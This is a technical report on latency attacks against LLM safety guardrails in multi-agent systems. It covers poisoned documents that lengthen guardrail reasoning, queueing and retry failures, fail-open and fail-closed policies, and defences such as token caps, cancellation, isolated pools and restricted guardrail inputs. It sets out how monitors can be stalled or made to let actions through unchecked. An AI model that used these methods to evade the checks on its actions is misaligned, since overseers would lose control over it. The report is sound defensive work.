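*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* provides more direct evidence. When an attack of fixed strength targeted the server's memory, running the model on four accelerators instead of two greatly reduced the delay. Eight accelerators had enough memory to absorb the attack.

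Requests can queue on some servers even when a cluster's average utilisation is low. Zou and colleagues replayed two hours of real agent traffic on a cluster with continuous batching. They first sent all of a session's requests to the same server, which let it reuse the session's KV cache. Queueing made up 25% of the average time to first token when the cluster was 29% busy, and 49% in a different hour of traffic when it was 45% busy. Some servers had queues while others were idle. A long guardrail check could similarly delay the agents that share its server, even if other servers have spare capacity.

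### Where agents still have to take turns

A check may pass through several layers of software before it reaches the model, and the layer with the lowest limit determines how many checks can run at once. A server with 16 slots runs only one check at a time if the program in front of it sends them one at a time.

One common cause is a lock, a piece of code that lets only one part of a program continue at a time. Programmers use locks to protect shared data, such as a conversation history or a log. If an agent holds the lock while it waits for the guardrail, no other agent can start a check, so the checks run one at a time, as in the supervisor test.

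A program may also have a fixed number of workers to handle requests. Evalap, a tool for evaluating language models, has eight, each handling one task at a time. If a guardrail service had eight workers and one was busy with a long check, the other seven could still handle requests. If it had only one worker, all other requests would have to wait until the check finished.

The model server has its own limit on how many requests it processes at once. On Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, a second request waits for the first by default, according to FAUN.dev's *How Many Requests One Model Handles at Once*. *How Ollama Handles Parallel Requests* (2025) gives the default as four parallel requests, or one if memory is short, so the default may depend on the version. Each extra slot for a parallel request needs its own KV cache, which gives operators a reason to keep the number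 low. FAUN.dev's *Choosing the Right Number of Parallel Slots* suggests starting with one or two slots on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and 8 to 16 on one with 48 GB or more.

Hosted providers may have thousands of slots, but they often limit how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute, and a company's agents share that limit if they all use the same account. The slowest check in the LangGraph test generated about 6,700 tokens per minute, as many as nine or ten normal checks. Nine such checks running at once would use up a limit of, say, 60,000 output tokens per minute.

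| Where the limit is | Effect of one long check on other agents |
|---|---|
| Lock in the application | All wait until it ends |
| One worker or one slot | All wait until it ends |
| Eight workers or 16 slots | Little, unless the others are nearly full |
| Token allowance at a provider | Less is left for them each minute |

When an allowance runs out, further requests are usually refused instead of queued, though the agents may experience this as a delay if their software keeps retrying. In the GateDrain experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a flood of attack traffic and added one allowance shared by all clients that hadn't logged in. The 99th-percentile delay for benign requests fell from 1,600 to 85 milliseconds, but the share of those clients' legitimate requests that were refused rose from 2.8% to 52.1%. This allowance counted requests. One that counted tokens could run out after far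 fewer requests if some were very long.

The model server's settings alone can't rule out blocking, because the limit may be in another layer. A simple test is to have one agent submit a harmless check that takes a minute or more, and another agent submit a short one a few seconds later. If the short check finishes first, the agents don't have to take turns. Repeating the test at the busiest time of day, with as many long checks as the operator wants the system to withstand, would show how much spare capacity there is.

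## What happens when a slow check is cut off?

Cutting off a slow check limits the delay but usually leaves the agent without a verdict, so the system needs a rule for what to do next. The guardrail may also keep running the check after the agent has stopped waiting, which keeps other agents blocked. Retries can keep the guardrail overloaded long after the original cause is gone.

### Caps, timeouts and cancellation

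A check can end early in three ways:

- A token cap is a hard limit on how many tokens the guardrail may generate in one check. The model server stops the check when it reaches the limit.
- A client timeout limits how long the agent's software waits. By itself, it has no effect on the guardrail.
- Cancellation makes the server abandon a check that nobody needs any more, which frees its slot and memory.

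Capping the guardrail's output also limits how much work it does, apart from reading the input. Gu and colleagues contrast this cap with asking a model to be brief. One such instruction shortened answers by about 48%, but the model can still exceed the requested length.

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Python library has a default timeout of 600 seconds, which applies to each wait for new data and not to the whole call. A 12-minute check therefore never reaches the limit if the guardrail sends its analysis piece by piece. If it sends everything at the end, the call times out after ten minutes and the library retries twice by default, so the agent could wait half an hour and still have no verdict.

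### How much delay does a token cap prevent?

In the earlier queueing example, one 730-second check per thousand raised the mean wait for a shared guardrail from 2.5 to 65 seconds. At 110 tokens per second, a cap of 4,000 tokens would stop the long check after about 36 seconds. The same formula then gives a mean wait of about 2.6 seconds.

| Token cap | Longest check | Mean wait, 1 long check in 1,000 | Mean wait, 1 in 100 |
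|---|---|---|---|
| About 82,000 (as in the experiment) | 730 s | 65 s | Grows without limit |
| 16,384 | 149 s | 4.9 s | 35 s |
| 8,192 | 74 s | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |
| 4,000 | 36 s | 2.6 s | 4.1 s |

The cap also makes the guardrail much harder to overload. Without it, the queue grows indefinitely once about 0.7% of checks run long. A 4,000-token cap raises that threshold to about 16%.

Lowering the cap can cut off harmless checks that need a long analysis. A normal check in the LangGraph test used roughly 710 tokens, so a 4,000-token cap leaves room for a check more than five times as long. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap does little harm where the work has a natural maximum, such as the number of objects in a road scene. Reasoning has no obvious maximum, so the operator must set the cap without knowing how hard the next legitimate case will be.

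### A timeout without cancellation

Suppose the briefing team has no token cap, but each worker stops waiting after 30 seconds and immediately resubmits its check. The shared guardrail handles one check at a time, in order of arrival. The reader's 730-second check comes first. The reader gives up after one attempt, but the guardrail doesn't receive a cancellation, so it keeps running the check.

The other three workers resubmit their checks every 30 seconds, which adds a check to the queue every ten seconds. When the long check ends, the guardrail starts with the old attempts and processes 139 checks that nobody is waiting for before it returns a verdict in time. That verdict comes almost 24 minutes after the reader's check began, and half of the delay comes after the long check ends.

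The table compares this with two alternatives. Times run from each worker's first attempt.

| Worker | 30 s timeout, no cancellation | 30 s timeout with cancellation | 4,000-token cap, no timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No verdict | No verdict | Probably no verdict |
| Filings | About 24 min | 25 s | 31 s |
| Directors | About 23 min | 20 s | 26 s |
| Court records | About 23 min | 15 s | 21 s |

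The timeout alone is worse for the other workers than no timeout, because without it they would wait only about 12 minutes. An operator who used both the cap and a 30-second timeout would need to lower the cap or lengthen the timeout, because the filings worker's 31 seconds under the cap would exceed the timeout.

A larger team might never recover. Six benign agents that each work for 35 seconds between checks would normally keep the guardrail about 75% busy. If all six resubmitted every 30 seconds, a new check would arrive every five seconds, exactly as fast as the guardrail can process them. The backlog would never shrink, and every verdict would come too late.

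### Why a retry loop can outlast its cause

Engineers call this a metastable failure, a term that Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A trigger, such as a surge in requests, pushes the system into a bad state, and a sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger ends. In the six-worker example, the long check is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect.

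These failures are a known cause of serious outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 of them at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half. The outages lasted about 1.5 to 73.5 hours where reports gave a duration. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests.

This can happen even to a system that normally runs well below its limit. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle ten requests per second and normally received five. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later. It recovered when they lowered the queue limit from 150 requests to 35. This probably worked because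 a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to process, by which time clients have given up, while a queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds.

A shorter surge is enough when a server runs near full capacity. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar server with a normal load of 9.5 requests per second. A 200-second surge filled its queue, which had not emptied 600 seconds later. Reducing the incoming load to 8 requests per second let the server recover quickly.

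In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) found two remedies in their model besides reducing the load. Clients could end the loop by waiting longer after each failed attempt. Serving original requests before retries also worked, without the extra waiting. For a shared guardrail, this would mean checking one worker's first attempt before another's third.

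Effects other than retries may also keep a system slow. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes servers for AI agents that stay slow after a surge because they can reuse less of their stored intermediate work. Suspending some of the work in progress restored these servers far more reliably than refusing new work.

### Cancellation doesn't always stop the loop

Cancelling the slow check solves the problem in the briefing example because that check alone causes it. Cancellation may not be enough once many checks are already waiting.

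Zhang and Wang tested this on vLLM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 270%. Clients timed out after 120 seconds and, when retries were on, retried up to three times. The table covers requests made in the 12 minutes after the surge.

| Retries | Cancellation | Requests answered | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
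| Off | Off | 72 to 75% | 8 to 9 min |
| Off | On | 89 to 91% | 6 min |
| On | Off | 0% | Not within 12 min |
| On | On | 13 to 15% | Not within 12 min |

With retries but no cancellation, each request turned into four pieces of work. This raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity, so the server could never catch up.

With cancellation, the server stopped working on abandoned requests within half a second, but 79 to 85% of the prompt text it processed still belonged to requests it later abandoned. The queue was about 120 seconds long, so a retry waited almost two minutes and typically reached the front less than half a second before its own timeout. The server began reading the prompt, the client timed out, and the next retry joined the back of the queue.

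Two other measures restored service. A retry budget, which refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts, removed the extra load but left almost half of the requests from the surge unanswered. Coalescing connects a retry to the work already in progress for the same request. With it, the server answered every request, though some late. Coalescing failed when the server cancelled work immediately, because the retry then had nothing to connect to. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed this.

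Coalescing is a reasonable choice when a check is slow because the server is busy. When the input text itself makes the check slow, coalescing avoids duplicate work, but the agent still has to wait for the long analysis, so the check also needs a token cap.

The test used ordinary requests, and the server collapsed only after large surges. It recovered, despite the retries, from a surge that left about 54 seconds of work, well below the 120-second timeout. A single long check can easily leave a larger backlog than that on a guardrail that takes one check at a time.

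### What should the agent do without a verdict?

A guardrail that writes its analysis before its verdict has no verdict to return if a cap or timeout stops it early. The system then either allows the action (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

Sometimes nobody has chosen whether an unfinished check should block or allow the content, and the outcome depends on how the software handles an incomplete answer. In the desktop guardrail that Zhou and colleagues tested, a truncated answer has no verdict, so the software treats it as "unsafe". In their LangGraph test, however, a guardrail that had used up its token limit passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. They don't report how often this happened.

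Their web-agent test compares the two policies directly. A GPT-4o-mini agent tried ten shopping tasks on a test website, and a guardrail checked each action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Guardrail tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 s | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
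| Attack, block after 30 s | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

Blocking actions when their checks timed out (failing closed) stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions. Allowing them instead (failing open) gave the highest success rate, even higher than without the attack. Zhou and colleagues explain that the poisoned text also made the guardrail reject legitimate actions, and failing open let those actions through.

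Ten tasks are too few to rank the policies by success rate. Even the largest gap, six tasks against three, would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the policy made no difference (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent). The individual actions are more informative. In the checkout task, under the policy that allows an action when its check times out, 10 of the 11 checks timed out, and the agent filled in the payment details and submitted the order without a review. The purchase was part of its task, so nothing harmful happened, but a harmful payment could have gone through the same way.

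The average checking time of 57.51 seconds is also hard to interpret, because it could not be that high if each step had one check that lasted at most 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, or why the condition without a timeout lists five timeouts.

Automatic retries could explain the long average. If the test software used OpenAI's Python library with its default of two retries, each timeout would involve three 30-second attempts, or 90 seconds. The 34 timeouts would then take 3,060 seconds. At an average of 57.51 seconds, all 55 steps took about 3,163 seconds, which leaves about five seconds for each of the other 21. The two totals are close, but that could be a coincidence, and the average might include other delays, such as the agent's planning.

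If retries are the reason, the operator's 30-second limit in effect allowed 90 seconds. The token counts might also be too low, because the client may never receive a count of the tokens the guardrail generated in an abandoned attempt.

### Does every fixed limit fail?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker wins under any fixed timeout policy. Failing open lets actions through without review, and failing closed stops legitimate work. They make the same argument about token caps.

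Gu and colleagues nevertheless consider hard limits the most direct defence. Attackers can learn to evade filters that look for hostile text, and in one study the paper cites, more than 98% of attacks got past each of three kinds of detector. A hard limit stops every long check at the same point, without having to detect hostile text. Its main drawback is that it also cuts off legitimate checks that need more room, which the operator can control by choosing the limit.

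A cap cannot supply the missing verdict, so the action of the agent that read the poisoned text may still be blocked or go ahead unchecked. But the cap does shorten the delay for the other agents. In the four-worker example, a 4,000-token cap cuts the filings worker's wait from 725 seconds to 31. An attack that blocks one document is much less serious than one that stops the whole team for 12 minutes.

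The dilemma that Zhou and colleagues describe remains, and it extends beyond guardrails. A limit works well only if the system can tolerate losing what the limit cuts off. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a chain of specialised models that had several safeguards, including limited buffers. The operator could either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discard 96.7% of the data.

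Failing closed also helps an attacker whose only aim is to block legitimate work. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) made safeguards reject harmless requests without slowing the checks.

### Policies between allowing and blocking everything

Zhou and colleagues tested only the two extremes. An operator could instead choose the response according to what the action can do.

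One option is to block only risky actions after a timeout. The shopping agent could still search and add items to the basket, but it could not pay. This would have stopped the unreviewed payment while letting most of the task continue. Fixed rules would have to decide which actions are risky, because asking the slow guardrail would bring back the delay. But the rules could miss danger that depends on context, such as a search query that contains private information.

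Another option is to ask a person to decide. This suits rare, important decisions, but an attacker can make the requests frequent. If each of the 34 timeouts in the blocking condition had led to a request for approval, the user would have received three or four per shopping task. People who get that many may start approving them without looking, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask.

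The system could also fall back on a faster check, such as a classifier that takes a fraction of a second. The agent would then always get a verdict, but an attacker who can force the switch could make the system use the weaker guardrail. In the AgentDojo results described earlier, a fast classifier missed more attacks than a model that audits the agent's reasoning. Gu and colleagues report a similar effect in the GateDrain experiment. Limiting access to the large cloud model sent more images to the smaller one on the device, and overall accuracy for benign users fell from 89.7% to 85.5% in their simulation.

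For most agents, combining these rules seems better than relying on any one of them. The system could allow actions that are easy to undo if a quick check finds nothing wrong, and hold the rest for a person to review. This judgement is based on the weaknesses above, because there is no published test of any of these policies against text written to cause delay.

### Why limits on each check don't limit the whole workflow

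A cap limits one check, but an attacker can cause many. The total work is the sum over all the checks that actually run:

largest total = number of checks × token cap

The table shows what this means if every check stops at 4,000 tokens, or about 36 seconds.

| Workflow | Checks | Total guardrail time |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, one check each | 3 | 1.8 min |
| Three specialists, three checks each | 9 | 5.5 min |
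| The same, with two retries per check | 27 | 16 min |
| Coding agent with 30 actions | 30 | 18 min |
| Three levels of branching | 39 | 24 min |
| Coding agent with 150 actions | 150 | 91 min |

Every check stays within its time limit, but the total delay can still exceed the 12 minutes that a single uncapped check took. In the desktop test, where every check was also capped, Zhou and colleagues put the total delay at 24 to 36 minutes per task.

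Gu and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical budget, with one limit on each step and another on all the work a single request can cause. The overall budget would have to include retries, repeated checks and any helpers the agents create. When it runs low, the system would postpone or drop less important work instead of failing completely.

A shared budget creates a new way to harm other agents. Suppose a briefing may use 20,000 guardrail tokens in total. Five checks that reach the 4,000-token cap would use all of them, and the workers that never saw the poisoned document would get no verdicts. The operator could prevent this by limiting the reader to, say, 8,000 tokens and reserving the rest. The operator would still need an overall limit, because with only individual limits, each new agent would raise the total.

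Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the work an attacker can cause across a whole system. One of their examples shows how a system can stay slow when only one step is limited. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects a video tracker has to match from one frame to the next. The limit held in one test, but an earlier step with no limit took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time.

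## Which designs limit how far the delay spreads?

The most promising designs keep outside text away from the slow guardrail, limit the length of each check's output, and stop one agent's long check from using capacity that the others need. Reusing verdicts can also avoid repeating a long check on copies of the same document. Researchers have tested few of these designs against text written to cause delay.

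| Design | What it limits | Test against deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding outside text from the guardrail | The text's influence on the check | None known |
| One-token verdicts or unwritten reasoning | The length of a check | None known |
| Verdict before explanation | The agent's wait, but not the guardrail's work | None known |
| Separate pools, quotas and priorities | The delay to other agents | Simulation of an image-recognition service |
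| Reusing verdicts | The number of checks on the same text | None known |
| Parallel and speculative checks | Normal waiting time only | None known |
| Filters for hostile text | Which texts reach the guardrail | The filter missed the texts |
| Stronger guardrail models | No fixed quantity | Analyses still ran long |

### What the guardrail reads

A document can't directly prolong a check if the guardrail never receives it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which it acts without asking the user to approve each step. In this mode, it hides the contents of files and web pages from the model that approves its actions.

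Anthropic chose this design to keep planted instructions from influencing the verdict, so any protection against delay is a side effect. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The guardrail never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

The guardrail also loses some useful information because it doesn't see the agent's prose or the tool outputs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the guardrail can't check whether the job number came from a search or the agent made it up. Overall, though, the restriction helped. When Anthropic included the prose and tool outputs, the guardrail did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

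Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code's auto mode as an integrated guardrail, like the one in OpenHands, where the agent's own model rates the risk of each action using the whole history, but Anthropic describes it as a separate model with a restricted input. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Claude Code, because they had no access to the guardrail outputs of commercial coding agents. The average slowdown of 25.9 times that they report for a poisoned README in OpenHands is therefore weak evidence about auto mode.

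Outside text can still reach auto mode's checks in several ways:

- The probe that scans tool outputs has to read the poisoned text. Anthropic doesn't say how long the probe takes. If it only computes a score, the text would have little effect on its running time.
- According to Anthropic's current documentation, the guardrail also reads the project's file of standing instructions for the agent. In a shared project, another contributor may be able to change that file.
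- The agent may copy outside text into a command or script, which the guardrail then has to evaluate.
- When a lead agent delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's checks. If the instruction quotes a poisoned page, the subagent's guardrail receives the quotation.

Auto mode checks a handoff when an agent delegates a task to a subagent and again when the subagent returns its result, and these checks could also take a long time. The first check can block the delegation. The second reviews everything the subagent did but can only attach a warning to the result.

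The guardrail's input has also grown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes adding information about the project, such as whether a repository is public and which files have unsaved changes. Anthropic made these and other changes after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the share of Apollo's attacks that the guardrail missed fell from 12% to 7%. The extra context probably helped, but each new source of information may also let in outside text.

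A team can hide documents from the guardrail that approves actions, but it can't hide text from a guardrail that has to inspect that text. In the LangGraph experiment, the guardrail checked the agents' messages, which contained the poisoned material. A team needs another way to limit the checks on messages.

### How much work one check can cause

A one-token verdict, like that of auto mode's first stage, gives a poisoned input no analysis to prolong. Only flagged actions go on to the stage that reasons in writing. If the first stage takes *t*₁ seconds, the second takes *t*₂, and the first flags a share *p* of actions, the average check takes:

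*t*₁ + *p* × *t*₂

Suppose the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and the second takes 5. If the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, as auto mode did, checking a harmless action takes about half a second on average. But an attacker who can't prolong the first stage might still make it flag more actions. In the OpenHands test, poisoned text led the model to rate harmless actions as risky. If every action were flagged, every action would wait for the slow stage. A one-token first stage therefore works best when the guardrail's input includes little outside text.

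The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The columns come from 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real cases in which the agent overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flags. It can clear them, sometimes wrongly, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guardrail detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

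Having two stages also helps when a long check times out, because the system can fall back on the first stage's provisional verdict of "block". In the web-agent test by Zhou and colleagues, blocking every action whose check timed out stopped 34 of 55 actions. If a first stage had flagged only 8.5% of the 55, the same policy would have stopped about five, assuming the poisoned text didn't cause more flags.

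An operator can also reduce the number of checks. Auto mode lets users approve narrow commands in advance, such as running a project's tests, and these skip the guardrail. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive variation of the command through. A stricter setting sends nearly all shell commands to the guardrail, which increases the delay.

Other guardrails reason without writing the reasoning down. RealGuard, developed by Liu and colleagues, repeatedly feeds its internal state back into the model before it answers. After each step it estimates whether it has reasoned enough, and it stops after six steps at most. Its three versions took 27, 49 and 57 milliseconds per decision. The largest averaged 1.6 steps, so even a text that always forced six would make this part of the check less than four times as long. The answer is still ordinary text, normally about 15 tokens, but the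 limit in the tests was 2,048, so an operator worried about delay should lower that limit.

If a guardrail gives its verdict before its explanation, the agent doesn't have to wait for the explanation, but writing it still uses capacity. YuFeng-XGuard, for example, gives its verdict in about 34 milliseconds and then writes for about 1.2 seconds. If a poisoned document made the explanation longer, other agents could have to wait while the guardrail writes text that nobody needs. The operator can prevent this by stopping the model after the verdict, or by having a different model write explanations on request. RealGuard uses a small separate model for this and limits each explanation to 256 tokens.

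The error rates below go with these speeds and follow from Liu and colleagues' figures for the share of harmful examples each guardrail caught.

| Guardrail | Time to verdict | Harmful requests missed | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B, written reasoning first | 792 ms | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| RealGuard-8B, unwritten reasoning | 57 ms | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, verdict first | 34 ms | 9.2% | 19.3% |
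| ThinkGuard-8B, verdict first | 38 ms | 16.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, verdict only | 29 ms | 36.6% | 46.4% |

A fast guardrail doesn't necessarily miss more. RealGuard and YuFeng-XGuard come close to GuardReasoner or beat it, while Llama Guard misses far more. Some of the differences arise because certain guardrails flag more readily and therefore miss less. The tests cover only single exchanges, not long chains of agent actions.

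Uber faced this choice when it built the one-token guardrail in *Persona Guardrail*. The model it uses took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 15% of a set of hostile test requests. A slower model approved 7% but took 150 milliseconds, which exceeded the 100-millisecond limit Uber had set.

Uber also limits how much the guardrail reads by rejecting prompts above a maximum length before they reach the accelerator. This affected 2.1% of production traffic. The limit reduces a delay that a cap on output does not address, because even a one-token verdict takes longer after a very long document. However, Uber designed the guardrail to defend against hostile users, and its evaluation excludes poisoned documents.

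Training can shorten a guardrail's usual reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum length. Gu and colleagues' survey describes the CoT-Valve method, which cut a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Training to be brief seems to have protected ShieldAgent in the desktop test, although Zhou and colleagues give no separate figure for planted text alone. Specialised training isn't enough by itself, since TS-Guard-8B, another purpose-built guardrail, looped in every test.

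### Who shares the guardrail

If a check can still run long, the operator can limit which other agents it delays, for example by dividing the guardrail's capacity into separate pools.

Suppose a guardrail can run two checks at once, and normal checks take five seconds on average and use half its capacity. Under the standard assumption that arrivals and durations are random, agents that share both slots wait an average of about 1.7 seconds for a check to start. If the operator reserves one slot for checks that involve outside documents and the other for the rest, and each gets half the traffic, the average wait rises to five seconds for both groups.

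Separate pools work better than a shared one when a check takes 730 seconds. In the shared system, that check leaves one slot available, which can only just handle the normal traffic, so a queue is likely to build until the check ends. With separate pools, agents in the unaffected pool still wait about five seconds. Separate pools therefore make agents wait longer under normal conditions but protect those in the unaffected pool when a check runs long. The extra wait under normal conditions is shorter when each pool has more slots.

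The right pool for a check depends on the text being checked as well as the agent. In the briefing team, the reader and the analyst are both legitimate agents, but the reader's message can carry poisoned text to the analyst. If only the reader's checks go to the pool for outside documents, the analyst's check can bring that text into the other pool. The system could instead label outside text and everything derived from it, and send all checks of labelled text to the outside-document pool. In a sequential pipeline, nearly every check would then go to that pool, so the separation would protect other teams more than the team running the pipeline.

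The best test of isolation comes from Gu and colleagues' work on GateDrain, the attack that makes devices send extra images to a shared cloud service. Their defence, Bounded Escalation, gives each client a quota. It also reserves the last half of the queue for logged-in clients and handles their requests first. An optional shared limit applies to all other clients.

The table shows the simulated results when the attacker spread its traffic over 250 identities. The delays are 99th percentiles.

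| Policy | Delay, logged-in clients | Delay, all benign clients | Legitimate requests refused, other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Quota per client | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved queue space | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All three and a joint limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

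Priority alone protected the logged-in clients almost completely, but the others waited so long that the overall delay tripled. The joint limit, which is the shared allowance described earlier, refused many requests. Refused requests don't count towards the delay, so the 85-millisecond delay is only for the requests that got through.

Quotas per identity can fail when an attack is spread over many identities. When the attacker used 25 identities, quotas cut the delay for logged-in clients to 252 milliseconds. When the attacker spread the same amount of work over 250 identities, each stayed below its quota and the protection vanished. A poisoned document that reaches 50 subagents could have a similar effect, because each subagent may stay within its own quota while their checks together overload the guardrail. The team also needs a joint limit for all checks that stem from the same document.

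These rules need some changes before they would suit a guardrail:

- The quotas count requests, which works when every image takes about 27 milliseconds. Safety checks can differ in length by a factor of more than 100. A burst of five checks, the allowance in the simulation, could occupy a guardrail for an hour. A quota for checks should therefore count tokens or seconds.
- The server never interrupts a request that has started. An urgent image waits a few hundredths of a second for the current one, but an urgent check could wait 12 minutes for a single slot. Priority therefore needs a token cap or a slot that long checks can't use.
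- A refused image still gets an answer from the smaller model on the device. A refused safety check leaves the agent with no verdict, unless a fast first stage has already supplied one.

Even without an attack, the policy raised the delay to 260 milliseconds for clients who weren't logged in, while lowering it from 166 to 91 for those who were. The system also refused about 1.2% of requests from each group.

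PD3F, another defence in Gu and colleagues' survey, has been tested directly on language models. It schedules requests by the resources they will probably need and ends excessive outputs early. Under attack, it increased the capacity available to users by up to 500% across six models. Those models were answering requests rather than checking them for safety, so the test doesn't show what happens when PD3F stops a guardrail before it gives a verdict.

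A related method, designed to save capacity, estimates each request's length and sends the request to a pool of suitable size. A poisoned document may look short but cause a long check, so the pool for short checks would still need a cap to enforce the estimate.

### When agents can share a verdict

If three specialists receive the same document, a system could check it once and give all three the result. If each check takes 730 seconds and all three run on one guardrail, this would cut the wait from 37 minutes to 12. With a 4,000-token cap and three levels of branching, it would replace 39 checks, which take 24 minutes of guardrail time, with one check of about 36 seconds.

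Verdict reuse differs from the caching that many model servers already do. In Uber's system, about 93% of the tokens in each prompt are the same instructions every time, so the server stores the intermediate results for that part. This saves reading time, but the guardrail still has to write an analysis for each copy, and caching doesn't make that analysis any shorter.

Reusing a stored verdict is safe only if nothing that affects it has changed. Agents can share a verdict on whether a document contains hostile instructions, because that usually depends on the text alone. But whether an agent may act on the document depends on the agent, its tools and the user's request. Uber's test set includes 288 messages that are acceptable for one agent and out of bounds for another, such as a travel request sent to a banking assistant. The travel assistant's stored "allow" would be wrong for the banking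 assistant.

An action's destination can matter just as much. In Anthropic's example, uploading code is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. Some of auto mode's misses occurred because the guardrail treated the approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for a new one. A system that reused verdicts for similar but not identical actions would make the same error by design.

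A stored verdict should therefore apply only to identical text, under the same policy and for the same question. It should be linked to the text rather than its web address, because a page can change after the check. These conditions limit the savings, since agents often summarise or reformat a document before passing it on, and each new version needs its own check.

Sharing a verdict also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose a guardrail misses a dangerous document 10% of the time. An average of 0.3 specialists receive the document whether three specialists use independent checks or share one verdict, but sharing raises the chance that all three receive it from one in a thousand to one in ten. The real increase is probably smaller, because separate checks of the same text tend to make the same mistake.

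The system can also record when a check reaches its limit. If checking the first copy of a document uses all 4,000 tokens without a verdict, the system can hold back the other copies instead of using another 4,000 tokens on each. This may be the most useful kind of reuse against deliberate delay, and it doesn't rely on an old "allow" verdict. However, a harmless document that is hard to check would stay blocked until someone reviewed it.

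### Why parallel and speculative checks don't limit a long one

The NeMo toolkit, which provided the guardrail in the LangGraph experiment, has two features that shorten ordinary waits. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* describes one of them, which runs several checks on a message at the same time, such as one for harmful content and one for staying on topic. The message then waits only for the slowest check. If two checks take three and five seconds, the wait falls from eight seconds to five. But if the slower check takes 730 seconds instead of five, the wait falls only from 733 seconds to 730.

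NVIDIA's example also limits each check to 50 tokens. At the speed of the longest checks in the LangGraph experiment, 50 tokens would take about half a second. That limit, rather than the parallel execution, would prevent a 12-minute check. It suits guardrails that return a short label but would cut off those that write out their reasoning first.

Speculative checking is the mode described at the start of this report, in which the main model composes its answer while the guardrail is still checking the user's request. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes this feature as experimental. The total wait is:

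max(time for the request check, time for the answer) + time for the answer check

In speculative mode, the input check runs while the answer is being generated, so it adds to the wait only if it finishes after the answer is ready. The output check starts once the answer is ready, so any delay there adds to the wait in full. Zhou and colleagues used NeMo to check the agents' output, so speculative mode would not have shortened that delay.

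An agent could apply the same idea to its own work by preparing a draft while it waits for approval. This would make a five-second check less noticeable, but during a 12-minute check the agent would soon run out of things to prepare. If the guardrail rejected the material, the agent would have to discard the draft.

### Input filters and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a widely used classifier for planted instructions could filter out poisoned documents before they reached the guardrail, which would prevent the delay. It rated their texts as almost certainly harmless. This was only one filter, however, and it had not been trained to detect text that causes delay. A filter built for that purpose might do better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

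In the GateDrain experiments, Gu and colleagues tried 12 ways of cleaning up images before the device classified them. The best one reduced the share of attack images that reached the cloud from 99.9% to 85.6%. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, at least 99.8% reached the cloud with every method. Text filters may behave differently, but a test against an attacker who ignores the filter is weak evidence of the filter's long-term value.

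Using a more capable model as the guardrail didn't solve the problem either. In Zhou and colleagues' standalone tests, the attack slowed all eight models, and neither the slowdown factors nor the loops tracked the models' general ability. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger models are more vulnerable because they follow the structure of the text more faithfully, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that greater capability was no protection among the models they tested.

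They suggest training guardrails specifically to resist such texts, but didn't try it. An operator who adopts a newer model still needs to limit what the model can write, because the operator can't tell from its behaviour on ordinary documents how it will respond to a hostile one.

### A design for the briefing team

The following design for the briefing team's supervisor and four workers combines the measures above. Each part addresses a known weakness, but nobody has tested them together.

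1. Fixed rules allow all four workers to search and read without a language-model check. None of them can send messages outside the team, spend money or delete files.
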